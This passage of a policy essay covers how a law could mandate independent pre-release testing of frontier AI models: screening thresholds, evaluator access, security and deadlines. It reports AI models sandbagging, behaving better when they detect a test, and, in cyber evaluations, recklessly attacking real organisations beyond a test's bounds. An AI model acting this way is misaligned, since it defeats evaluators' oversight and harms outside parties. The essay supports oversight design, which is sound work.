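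Suppose developers notify the regulator of 20 models in a year, and 4 of them are truly above the capability threshold. Suppose also that the screening test catches 90% of those 4 and wrongly flags 25% of the other 16.

- Correctly flagged: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 models
- Wrongly flagged: 16 × 0.25 = 4 models
- Full evaluations: 3.6 + 4 = 7.6
- Dangerous models missed: 4 − 3.6 = 0.4

These are averages over many years, so a rate of 0.4 means two missed models every five years. If misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one model in a given year is about 34%.

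The regulator can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the test flags a model, but the test will then flag more harmless models. The next table shows the effect of changing only that score, using assumed catch rates and false flags for each setting.

| Score needed for a flag | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Full evaluations | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
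| High | 75% | 10% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Medium, as above | 90% | 25% | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Low | 97.5% | 50% | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| No screening, full evaluation for all | 100% | 100% | 20 | 0 |

Moving from the high score to the medium one adds 3 evaluations a year and catches 0.6 additional dangerous models, or 5 evaluations for each extra model caught. Moving from medium to low takes about 14 evaluations for each extra model caught, and dropping the screen to test every model takes 81. If a full evaluation lasts 20 business days, the medium score requires 152 team-days a year, which one evaluation team could manage if the releases did not overlap. Testing every model would require 400 team-days.

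Whether catching one more dangerous model is worth 14 evaluations depends on what the model could do. Most people would probably accept a month's delay for 14 products to catch a model that could help someone make a pandemic weapon, but they might not accept it to catch one that could modestly improve phishing emails. A regulator could therefore set a lower triggering score for biology than for some kinds of cybercrime.

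At the medium setting, slightly more than half of the flagged models would turn out to be below the threshold. A flag should therefore lead only to a full evaluation. If it also led to a public warning or a ban on release, developers would have good reason to fight every flag in court.

Developers and evaluators both need a way to challenge the screen's result. If a developer thinks its model was wrongly flagged, the full evaluation will usually be the best way to find out, so an appeal should not postpone it. Challenges from evaluators are more important. An approved evaluator should be able to ask the regulator to order a full test of a cleared model if it has specific evidence, such as an incident inside the company or a better way to draw out the model's capabilities. The regulator would have to answer within days and give reasons.

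The arithmetic also assumes that misses happen by chance. A developer could train its model on tasks that resemble the screen, or the model could recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. The missed models might then include the most dangerous ones. Keeping some tasks secret would help with the first problem. The regulator could also pick some cleared models at random for a full evaluation. In the example, 12.4 models a year pass the screen and 0.4 of them are dangerous. Picking one a year would find a missed model about once every 31 years, so random checks would mainly serve to discourage cheating.

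The regulator would still need the power to designate models below the compute threshold, because those models would otherwise never be screened. That power will become more important every year as training becomes more efficient.

### When to test a model again

Developers change models after testing them, so a statute must say when an earlier result stops being valid. SB 53 leaves much of that decision to the developer. The developer's published framework must define when a model has been "substantially modified enough" to need a new report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

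The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition has the same circularity, because someone must first judge whether the change could increase the risk. The Under Secretary would have to write more precise criteria within 180 days of enactment. Those criteria should explicitly include further training, since the definition's examples all concern features and methods of release.

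Anthropic's framework would require a new public report when a model released for general access is materially more capable than any its developer has previously deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The second condition is valuable because a developer can make a model more dangerous without further training by switching off a filter. For the first condition, the developer would have to make another capability measurement itself.

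A full test after every change would be impractical. A developer that updated its model once a month would need 240 business days of testing a year, almost the whole working year. A better rule would require a new screening test after defined events, and a full evaluation only if the result had changed significantly. The events could include a set amount of further training, access to powerful new tools, a large increase in the number of agents working together, or the removal of a safeguard.

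The law should require developers to compare each updated model with the last version that had a full evaluation. If they compare each update only with the one before it, a developer can make ten improvements of 5%, never trigger a rule that requires testing after a 10% gain, and end up with a model that scores 63% higher. Evaluations should also expire, perhaps after six months, because users and researchers find new ways to get more out of a model that has not changed.

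A developer should have to admit evaluators again before it publishes a model's weights, even if the model has already passed a full evaluation as an online service. Once outsiders can download the model, the developer cannot withdraw it. Outsiders can also alter it, and Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original does not carry over to the altered versions. The developer should therefore also have to let evaluators fine-tune the model before release to see what it can do without its safeguards.

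## Specifying the access that must be given

If a law gave evaluators "reasonable access", the developer would decide what was reasonable until a court ruled otherwise, and by then it would probably have released the model. Existing texts use terms that are hardly more precise: "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, "sufficient technical access" in the AEF-1 standard, and whatever an IVO reasonably needs in the FRONTIER Act. A developer could claim to meet any of these by giving evaluators a slow connection to an early version of the model, with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden. An evaluator with only that access might honestly report that a dangerous model was harmless.

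### The right version, with and without safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Some outsiders concluded that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to tests of an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Epoch AI estimates that this version was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

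The law should therefore require developers to give evaluators the version they intend to release, and to replace it if that version changes before launch. For a model that stays inside the company, the law should require access to the most capable version in use. Developers can provide this access, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each did when they gave METR their most capable internal models in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

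An evaluator who sees only the public version may mistake a refusal for inability. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed, but an evaluator who tests only that version can't tell whether the safeguards work and may report a danger that few users could reach. The law should require developers to provide both versions. Developers now decide for themselves which versions to provide. After incidents in outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards.

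### Query volume and speed

A model working on a hard problem may read and write millions of tokens as it tries one approach after another. If the evaluator has to stop it early, the model looks unable to solve the problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured this effect by giving six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

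| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
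| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains from extra tokens varied widely between models, and no single limit suits every test. Extra tokens barely helped on HealthBench, but in a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a limit that looks generous today will understate later models' abilities by more.

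Slow access can restrict testing as effectively as an explicit limit. That set has 71 exercises, so five attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens. At 5 million tokens an hour, this would take 148 days of continuous running. Finishing in four weeks would require more than 26 million tokens an hour. These figures are maximums, since a successful attempt usually ends early, but they show why a law should let the evaluator set the number and length of attempts and require the developer to supply enough capacity to run them.

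### What three attempts can miss

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack that takes 32 steps to gain control of a company's network. A human would need about 20 hours to do this, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

If its true success rate was 30% and the attempts were independent, the chance that all *n* attempts failed was 0.7^*n*. The last column below shows the 95% upper bound on the true success rate for an evaluator who saw only failures, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

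| Attempts | Chance of no success if the true rate is 30% | Upper bound after no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 59 | Below 0.1% | 5% |

With three attempts, an evaluator would have had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the attack succeed. Ten attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one success, but ten failures would not have ruled out a success rate of about one in four (a one-sided bound; the usual two-sided interval would reach 31%). Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Lowering the one-sided bound to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, or as many as 5.9 billion tokens at AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

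Reports should include how far each attempt got, because partial results make a small test less misleading. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. An evaluator who saw three attempts fail near the end would have good reason to ask for more attempts.

Even AISI's ten attempts understated the model's ability. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and in May AISI received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six could be chance, but the second result makes a real improvement more likely. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had received this newer checkpoint in April.

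The test could also overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Reasoning, fine-tuning and internals

An evaluator who cannot see a model's reasoning may mistake a disguised refusal for inability, or miss cheating and rate the model too highly. Evaluators with deeper access can also edit the reasoning to see whether the model's behavior changes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator without this access could have taken the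 model's good behavior under test as typical. The experiment required changing the reasoning, so a right only to read it would not have been enough.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out relevant information. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found unwritten signs that it recognized a test at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. Methods for interpreting activations can be wrong, but without them an evaluator might conclude that the model hardly ever recognized tests. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness and saw some kinds of bad behavior increase. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

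Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model hides by deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers built models that did this, and testers who could only send queries failed to identify them. A little further training reliably restored the hidden performance. It sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so a higher score after training does not prove concealment. But without fine-tuning, an evaluator could report that a model lacks an ability it is hiding.

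None of this necessarily requires a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can let evaluators run many of these analyses through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. As of January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. A statute should require developers to let evaluators perform operations such as reading and altering activations, and should allow direct access to the weights only where an interface cannot support the test. Direct access might be needed, for example, to test whether someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, a danger the evaluator could otherwise underestimate.

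### The developer's results, its staff and time

The evaluator needs the developer's own test results, including the methods, the number of runs and the unfavorable results. When a model scores badly, the evaluator has to know whether the model or the test was weak, and a much higher score from the developer's team would be a reason to look again. Without that score, the evaluator could publish the low one as independent confirmation that the model was safe. A yes-or-no statement that the two sets of results agree is not enough because, as Charnock and colleagues note, developers sometimes report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous.

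The developer's staff can prevent simpler mistakes. A model's performance depends on its harness, the software that lets it use tools, and an evaluator who sets this up badly may blame the model for a software fault. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for outside assessors and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. A guide cannot cover every problem, so the law should also require the developer to name someone who can answer technical questions promptly. Interviews with other staff can show that a company ignores a written procedure that looks sound.

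If the testing period is too short, readers can easily mistake an evaluator's failure to find problems for evidence that there are none. A short period also makes other access less useful, since an evaluator with a week may never read a thousand pages of internal results. Deeper access can save some time. For example, an evaluator who can see the probabilities of possible next words can make a more precise estimate from fewer samples. But some hidden flaws are very hard to find through queries, however long the evaluator has. The testing period should start only when the evaluator has everything the law requires. Otherwise, a developer could use up half of it fixing a broken connection.

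### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine many of these elements into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, several checkpoints, a version that does not refuse, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Outline of the training data, operating instructions, safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
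| AL2 | Fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients (the signals that guide training), custom training goals, direct access to filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

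They derived the levels from public evaluation reports, existing standards, research on openly available models and discussions with experts. They then matched the levels to three terms in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This makes the levels useful for interpreting the code, but less reliable as a measure of what evaluators need. AL2 counts as the state of the art largely because developers had already granted most of its elements at some point. If developers had granted less access, the same method would have produced a lower standard. Even so, the one week evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls short of AL1.

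Apollo Research sets a higher minimum than AL2 for tests of whether a model might deceive people or escape their control. It thinks evaluators should get activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. It specialises in finding deception, so it has an interest in getting this access and also has experience working without it. The gap between written and unwritten test awareness in Mythos Preview supports its position.

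The access levels fit a two-stage trigger quite well. AL1's model access would be enough for a short screening test, though the test would have to be shorter than 20 days. A flagged model would get a full evaluation at AL2, with access to activations added for questions about deception. AL3 would suit cases where a regulator intends to decide whether to allow a release based on the result.

### Four levels of assurance

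Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a company can justify. Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and aviation and nuclear power use similar ideas. For the highest level, Brundage and colleagues borrow from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat.

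| Level | Length and access | A question it can answer | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and some internal documents | Do standard tests reveal dangerous abilities in this system? | Hidden abilities; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Did the company run the tests it reported and follow its release rules? | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
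| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Has the company hidden a major training run? | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Would cheating come to light even if a determined company tried to hide it? | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

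The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels might become feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

A law on testing before release should set an access level for each model. AAL-2 would suit a regular audit of the whole company, but it takes months, so requiring it before every release would delay each launch. The law should also list what each level includes, because Brundage and colleagues group the model's scores for possible next words with black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box.

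### Drafting the clause

A model access clause could require the developer to:

1. supply the version it plans to release, or the most capable version in internal use, and replace it if it changes materially;
2. supply that version both with its normal safeguards and with as few as possible;
3. provide enough capacity for the number, length and speed of attempts that the evaluator reasonably specifies;
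4. show the model's unedited reasoning and let the evaluator alter it;
5. allow fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data;
6. let the evaluator read and alter activations, with direct access to the weights only where a test needs it;
7. hand over its own test methods and results, including unfavorable ones;
8. name staff who will answer questions within two working days, and make others available for interview;
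9. allow at least 20 business days, starting when all the required access works.

Apollo Research's proposal for equal access would be a useful addition to the list. If the developer's own testers used a method, outside evaluators would get equivalent access unless the developer could show that the evaluators did not need it. This would cover new techniques without an amendment. It could not replace the list, because a developer that did little testing of its own would owe outsiders very little access.

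The evaluator should have to disclose the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* suggests that the disclosure cover the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The evaluator should also list anything the developer withheld and explain which conclusions this weakened. Brundage and colleagues would go further by having auditors draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors can.

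Critics could object that such a detailed statute would soon be out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many evaluations used to treat models as chatbots. A law written then might have guaranteed that evaluators could question a model, but not that they could test it with tools. NIST has proposed keeping specific technical instructions out of a general standard for AI testing because the methods are changing quickly. Charnock and colleagues also expect their access levels to need revision.

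The statute should set the lasting duties and leave the technical detail to secondary rules, which a regulator can change without a new act. For example, the statute would require visible reasoning, while the rules would set file formats, token budgets and the number of attempts for each kind of test. The EU already divides the work this way, with a general power in the AI Act and the technical means of access in the Commission's implementing regulation. The regulator might write the rules late or let developers weaken them, so the statute should contain default figures that apply until the rules are ready. It should also forbid the regulator to go below those figures without publishing evidence that a smaller test would be as reliable.

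## Protecting secrets and containing the tests

Much of the access that evaluators need for a thorough test would also be useful to a thief. Tests can go wrong even when everyone involved is honest. In several tests in 2026, models broke into real companies.

### The security objection

Each outside party with deep access gives an attacker another organisation to break into and more people to bribe. The worst loss would be the weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Training methods are also worth stealing, since a competitor could use them to build a similar model. Test results can be dangerous too if they list what a model can do and which requests got past its filters, because an attacker can try the same requests on the public version.

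Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally pass on what it has learned. They consider leaks unlikely and argue that the benefits may outweigh the risks, since developers often choose to invite evaluators in.

That argument is much weaker when the law compels access. A developer that signs an agreement has decided to trust that particular evaluator. Under a legal mandate, it might have to admit an evaluator whose security it considered poor and show that evaluator its most sensitive material, such as the model architecture that Anthropic keeps from METR. Developers could also argue that trade secrets are constitutionally protected property.

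### What RUSI's task force found

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a task force on this problem. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 participants included developers' staff, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google funded the work. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models and assumes that they have a contract or memorandum with the developer, so it does not deal with evaluators whom a developer has to admit against its will.

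Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to seven security risks and to harmful use of the model. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. They list safeguards by risk, and the table matches them to types of access.

| Type of access | Risks rated high | Main safeguards against them |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Bypassing the model's safeguards | Time-limited testing; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
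| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Secure hardware that prevents copying; session logs; staff screening; destruction of data |
| Changing the model | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; access that outlasts the test | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting; logins that expire automatically |
| System prompts and settings | None above medium | Multifactor login; automatic expiry; secure handling |
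| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities; accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval; techniques that obscure individual records; secure handling |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; security training; incident notification |
| Tools and outside connections | Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry; checks when an evaluator leaves |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the test | Multifactor login; hardware keys; automatic expiry |

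Changing the model ranked as the riskiest type of access, and queries and evaluation results ranked as the least risky overall. But even queries carry some risk, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation of it.

Hurel and colleagues rate tampering as a high risk when evaluators can change a model, but their list of safeguards has no entry for it. This gap matters for any law that lets evaluators fine-tune models. The simplest remedy would be to let evaluators alter only a separate copy on the developer's servers and have the developer delete it after the test, so that a tampered version could not reach the public.

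Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and few of their examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a more recent report that a small group in a private online forum got into a limited-release model on the day Anthropic announced it. These cases are good evidence for controlling logins and against handing out copies, but they are little help in estimating how often a vetted evaluator working through a secure interface would leak.

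The task force focused on people who steal or mishandle access and set aside models that misbehave on their own. RUSI published the paper in May 2026, the same month a Google model broke into three companies' systems during a test.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

Irregular, a contractor with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models' hacking abilities for leading developers. In a typical exercise, the model has to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. Irregular mistakenly left some of its test environments connected to the internet, and models from four developers attacked real organisations.

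Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In the most serious, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

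Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google's case became public in September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said its model stopped each time before doing further damage.

Irregular was responsible for the test environment. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company enabled internet access unintentionally, and that its engineers had picked a fictional company name without realising it matched a real website. But Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and accepted that either could have checked the connection beforehand or monitored the runs more closely.

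The models were also partly at fault. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model to stay within the limits of a test.

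Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it typically runs thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. A longer testing period would also help by giving evaluators time to check the environment before they start.

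Irregular disabled the evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions on which it resumed them:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
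- The evaluator first has the model look for ways out, under close human supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for targets elsewhere.
- The prompt states which systems the model may and may not touch.
- An automated monitor follows each run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

These conditions are sensible, but a developer wrote them for its own evaluators. Under a statutory right, a developer could keep adding conditions until only its preferred evaluators qualified, so the regulator should set the conditions. The ban on internet access also makes tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, and a model might look less dangerous without it. The regulator could allow a connection for tests that need one, as long as someone can stop the run at once.

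Moving the tests to a government body would not remove the danger. In August the UK's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing, for which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

All of these tests took place by agreement, so compulsion did not cause the accidents. But compulsion would probably lead to more tests by more organisations, so a statute should make safe testing a condition of the right to test. Most of the available safeguards reduce the evaluators' independence or the depth of their tests.

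### Vetting

Where the law compels developers to give evaluators access, a regulator has to vet the evaluators, because the developer can no longer decide whom to trust. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening an evaluator's staff and assessing its security before it gets access. A practical licensing exam could also check whether the evaluator can contain a test, for example by hiding an internet connection in the test environment for the evaluator to find.

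The developer should be able to object to a particular evaluator by presenting evidence of a problem, such as a recent breach or an employee's ties to a competitor. The regulator would rule on the objection within days.

Strict vetting can make testing less independent by shrinking the pool of evaluators. Background checks may exclude foreign researchers, and a small non-profit may not be able to afford the same security as a large consultancy. The regulator can limit this problem by basing the requirements on how much access each evaluator gets. A group that only sends queries to a model needs less security than one that handles its weights.

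### The developer's premises or a secure facility

Testing on the developer's premises avoids sending weights and confidential documents elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including document review rooms, escorts and temporary accounts that deactivate automatically.

The drawback is that the developer can watch the tests, which is why the European Commission can order developers to disable logging. But without logs, a theft might go unnoticed. A law could let the developer record who connects and how much data leaves, while the record of questions and answers goes to the regulator, which would open it only if it suspected a leak or an accident.

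A secure facility run by a public body would keep the developer from watching the tests, but it would mean another copy of the model to protect. It makes the most sense for classified tests and for cases where the evaluator has reason to think the developer is interfering.

### Access without copying

Testing through an interface, with the weights left on the developer's servers, would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's. But an evaluator can sometimes work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

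An interface supports only the operations built into it. Hurel and colleagues recommend tailoring it to a defined task, which is good for security but could stop an evaluator from following up a surprising result. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware where people can analyse data without seeing or copying all of it, could allow deeper tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

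The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer will release. The law could require the developer to record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, which the regulator would later compare with the fingerprint of the released version.

### Split duties

Splitting duties prevents any one person from both accessing the most sensitive material and removing it. One person might run the tests while a colleague approves every file that leaves. An evaluator could also assign different people to read the training data and to use the version of the model without safeguards.

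Dividing the work so that no evaluator sees all the evidence makes some problems harder to find. The person who sees a model give a strange answer may need the training data to explain it. A group of five could hardly divide the work. A reasonable rule would require two people to approve any material that leaves, but let one named lead evaluator see all the evidence.

### Confidentiality and urgent danger

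An evaluator should normally not disclose the weights, the training methods or any details that would help an attacker. The exception for urgent danger must specify what counts as danger and whom the evaluator may tell. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. A statute should require evaluators to tell the regulator too, because the developer might do nothing.

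The clause could read: "An evaluator may disclose confidential information to the regulator, and to anyone in immediate danger, if the evaluator reasonably believes that a model is causing or is about to cause serious harm. The evaluator shall disclose only what the recipients need to prevent the harm." The developer could not sue over a disclosure that met these terms.

Even with this exception, the evaluator could not discuss some findings publicly, and readers could not check the evidence behind its conclusions. A broader exception would allow more openness, but the evaluator could then publicise a way around a model's safeguards by raising a single mistaken alarm.

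### Insurance and liability

Hurel and colleagues propose liability waivers for good-faith research. A waiver can stop a developer from suing its evaluator, but it cannot bind a company whose systems the model broke into, and that company needs someone to claim against. Anthropic and Irregular both missed the open connection, and a law that held only one side liable would give the other less reason to check. The law could instead let the victim recover the full loss from either of them and leave the two to divide the cost according to fault.

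Liability for damage caused by a test could bankrupt a small evaluator. Suppose a test causes $50 million in damage and the evaluator has $5 million of insurance. The law could cap the evaluator's liability at the insured amount if it followed the security rules, and remove the cap if it was reckless. With the cap in place, someone else would have to pay the other $45 million. If the regulator assigned the evaluator, the developer could reasonably object to paying for the evaluator's mistakes, so a fund financed by all developers would be fairer.

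Insurance can also limit what evaluators test. An insurer might refuse to cover tests with internet access or without safeguards, and these tests are often the most informative. The evaluator or the fund should hold the policy, because a developer that bought it could let the coverage lapse after a critical report.

### Incident reporting

Developers have handled disclosure differently. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew about its incident in May, but that it did not need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked. The public found out only after a newspaper reported the case in September. Irregular published an account in August, but The Record noted that it did not specify how many incidents had occurred.

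The law should require evaluators and developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system to the regulator and the victim, perhaps within 72 hours of discovery. This should apply even if the model stopped by itself, because the next model might not stop. An evaluator should also have to warn every other developer whose models it tests in the same environment, since a single contractor's mistake affected four competitors. Both evaluators and developers should keep full records. Anthropic's first search missed an incident and its first explanation was too generous, and it could correct both only because it still had the transcripts.

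A developer might use an evaluator's honest report as a reason to exclude the evaluator, and an evaluator that feared this might avoid risky but useful tests. The regulator, rather than the developer, should therefore decide whether to suspend an evaluator, and should appoint a replacement quickly if it does. A developer should still be able to halt a dangerous test immediately. Days lost to a halt should not count towards the testing period, or a developer could use up the evaluator's time by declaring an emergency.

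## Setting deadlines and consequences

Even an evaluator with full access may have no effect on a release, because the developer can launch the model before testing ends or go ahead despite a worrying report. A statute therefore needs to set a timetable and specify the consequences of a bad finding, a late report or a refusal.

### A timetable for one release

The following schedule allows eight weeks for an evaluation and two more for reactions to it.

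| Weeks before planned release | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | The developer notifies the regulator, which reserves an evaluator |
| 10 | Access begins, and the evaluator sets up its tests |
| 8 to 4 | The evaluator tests the model for 20 business days |
| 4 to 2 | The evaluator writes its report, and the developer checks it for secrets |
| 2 | The regulator and the developer receive the full report on the same day |
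| 2 to 0 | The developer responds, and the regulator decides whether to act |

The evaluator can set up its tests on an early version and switch to a near-final one when testing begins.

Recent US policy allows much less time. The White House first proposed a 90-day window for the voluntary review in its June 2026 executive order, then cut it to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty calendar days include about 21 business days, so a test lasting 20 business days would leave about one for preparation and reporting.

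A statute can delay a release until the evaluator finishes testing, or until someone is satisfied with the result. A regulator enforcing the first rule only has to check whether the evaluator has reported, but enforcing the second requires it to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release.

If a company uses a model only internally, the deadline could be counted from the model's first use outside the team that trained it, and the penalty for missing the deadline would have to be a limit on internal use.

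### What should follow a bad finding

| Outcome | What the developer must do | Who can stop the release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Let the evaluator publish its findings | Nobody | The people at risk may have no way to act on them |
| Written response | Answer each finding before release | Nobody | A well-written excuse is enough |
| Suspension | Hold or withdraw the model | A regulator or a court | Officials may be wrong or biased |

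Publishing the test results is the easiest consequence to impose, and no official has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It relies on customers, insurers and investors to react. That may work for a coding assistant that leaks its users' files, because the users can switch to another product. It works badly for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the victims are not the developer's customers.

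A duty to respond to evaluators' findings makes it harder for a developer to ignore a serious problem. The developer would have to say which findings it accepted, what it had changed and why it rejected the rest, and a senior officer would sign the response. If an accident followed, a court could see what the developer had known. But a developer could meet the duty by writing "we consider this risk acceptable" and then release the model the same day. The evaluator should at least be able to publish a reply.

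Suspension is the only one of the three that can prevent harm when the developer disagrees with the evaluator. Anthropic set out several versions of this power in its June framework. In one, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place, and not on its own view of the risk. This protects developers from arbitrary officials, but the agency would be unable to act if it learned from classified intelligence of a danger the evaluator had missed.

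A regulator can act faster than a court but is easier to pressure. Anthropic's framework suggests using both by letting a temporary measure take effect immediately in an emergency and lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it. For evaluations before release, a regulator might be able to delay a model's release for 14 days when an evaluator reports a danger named in the statute, but would need a judge's approval to delay it longer.

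### OpenAI's proposal for release by default

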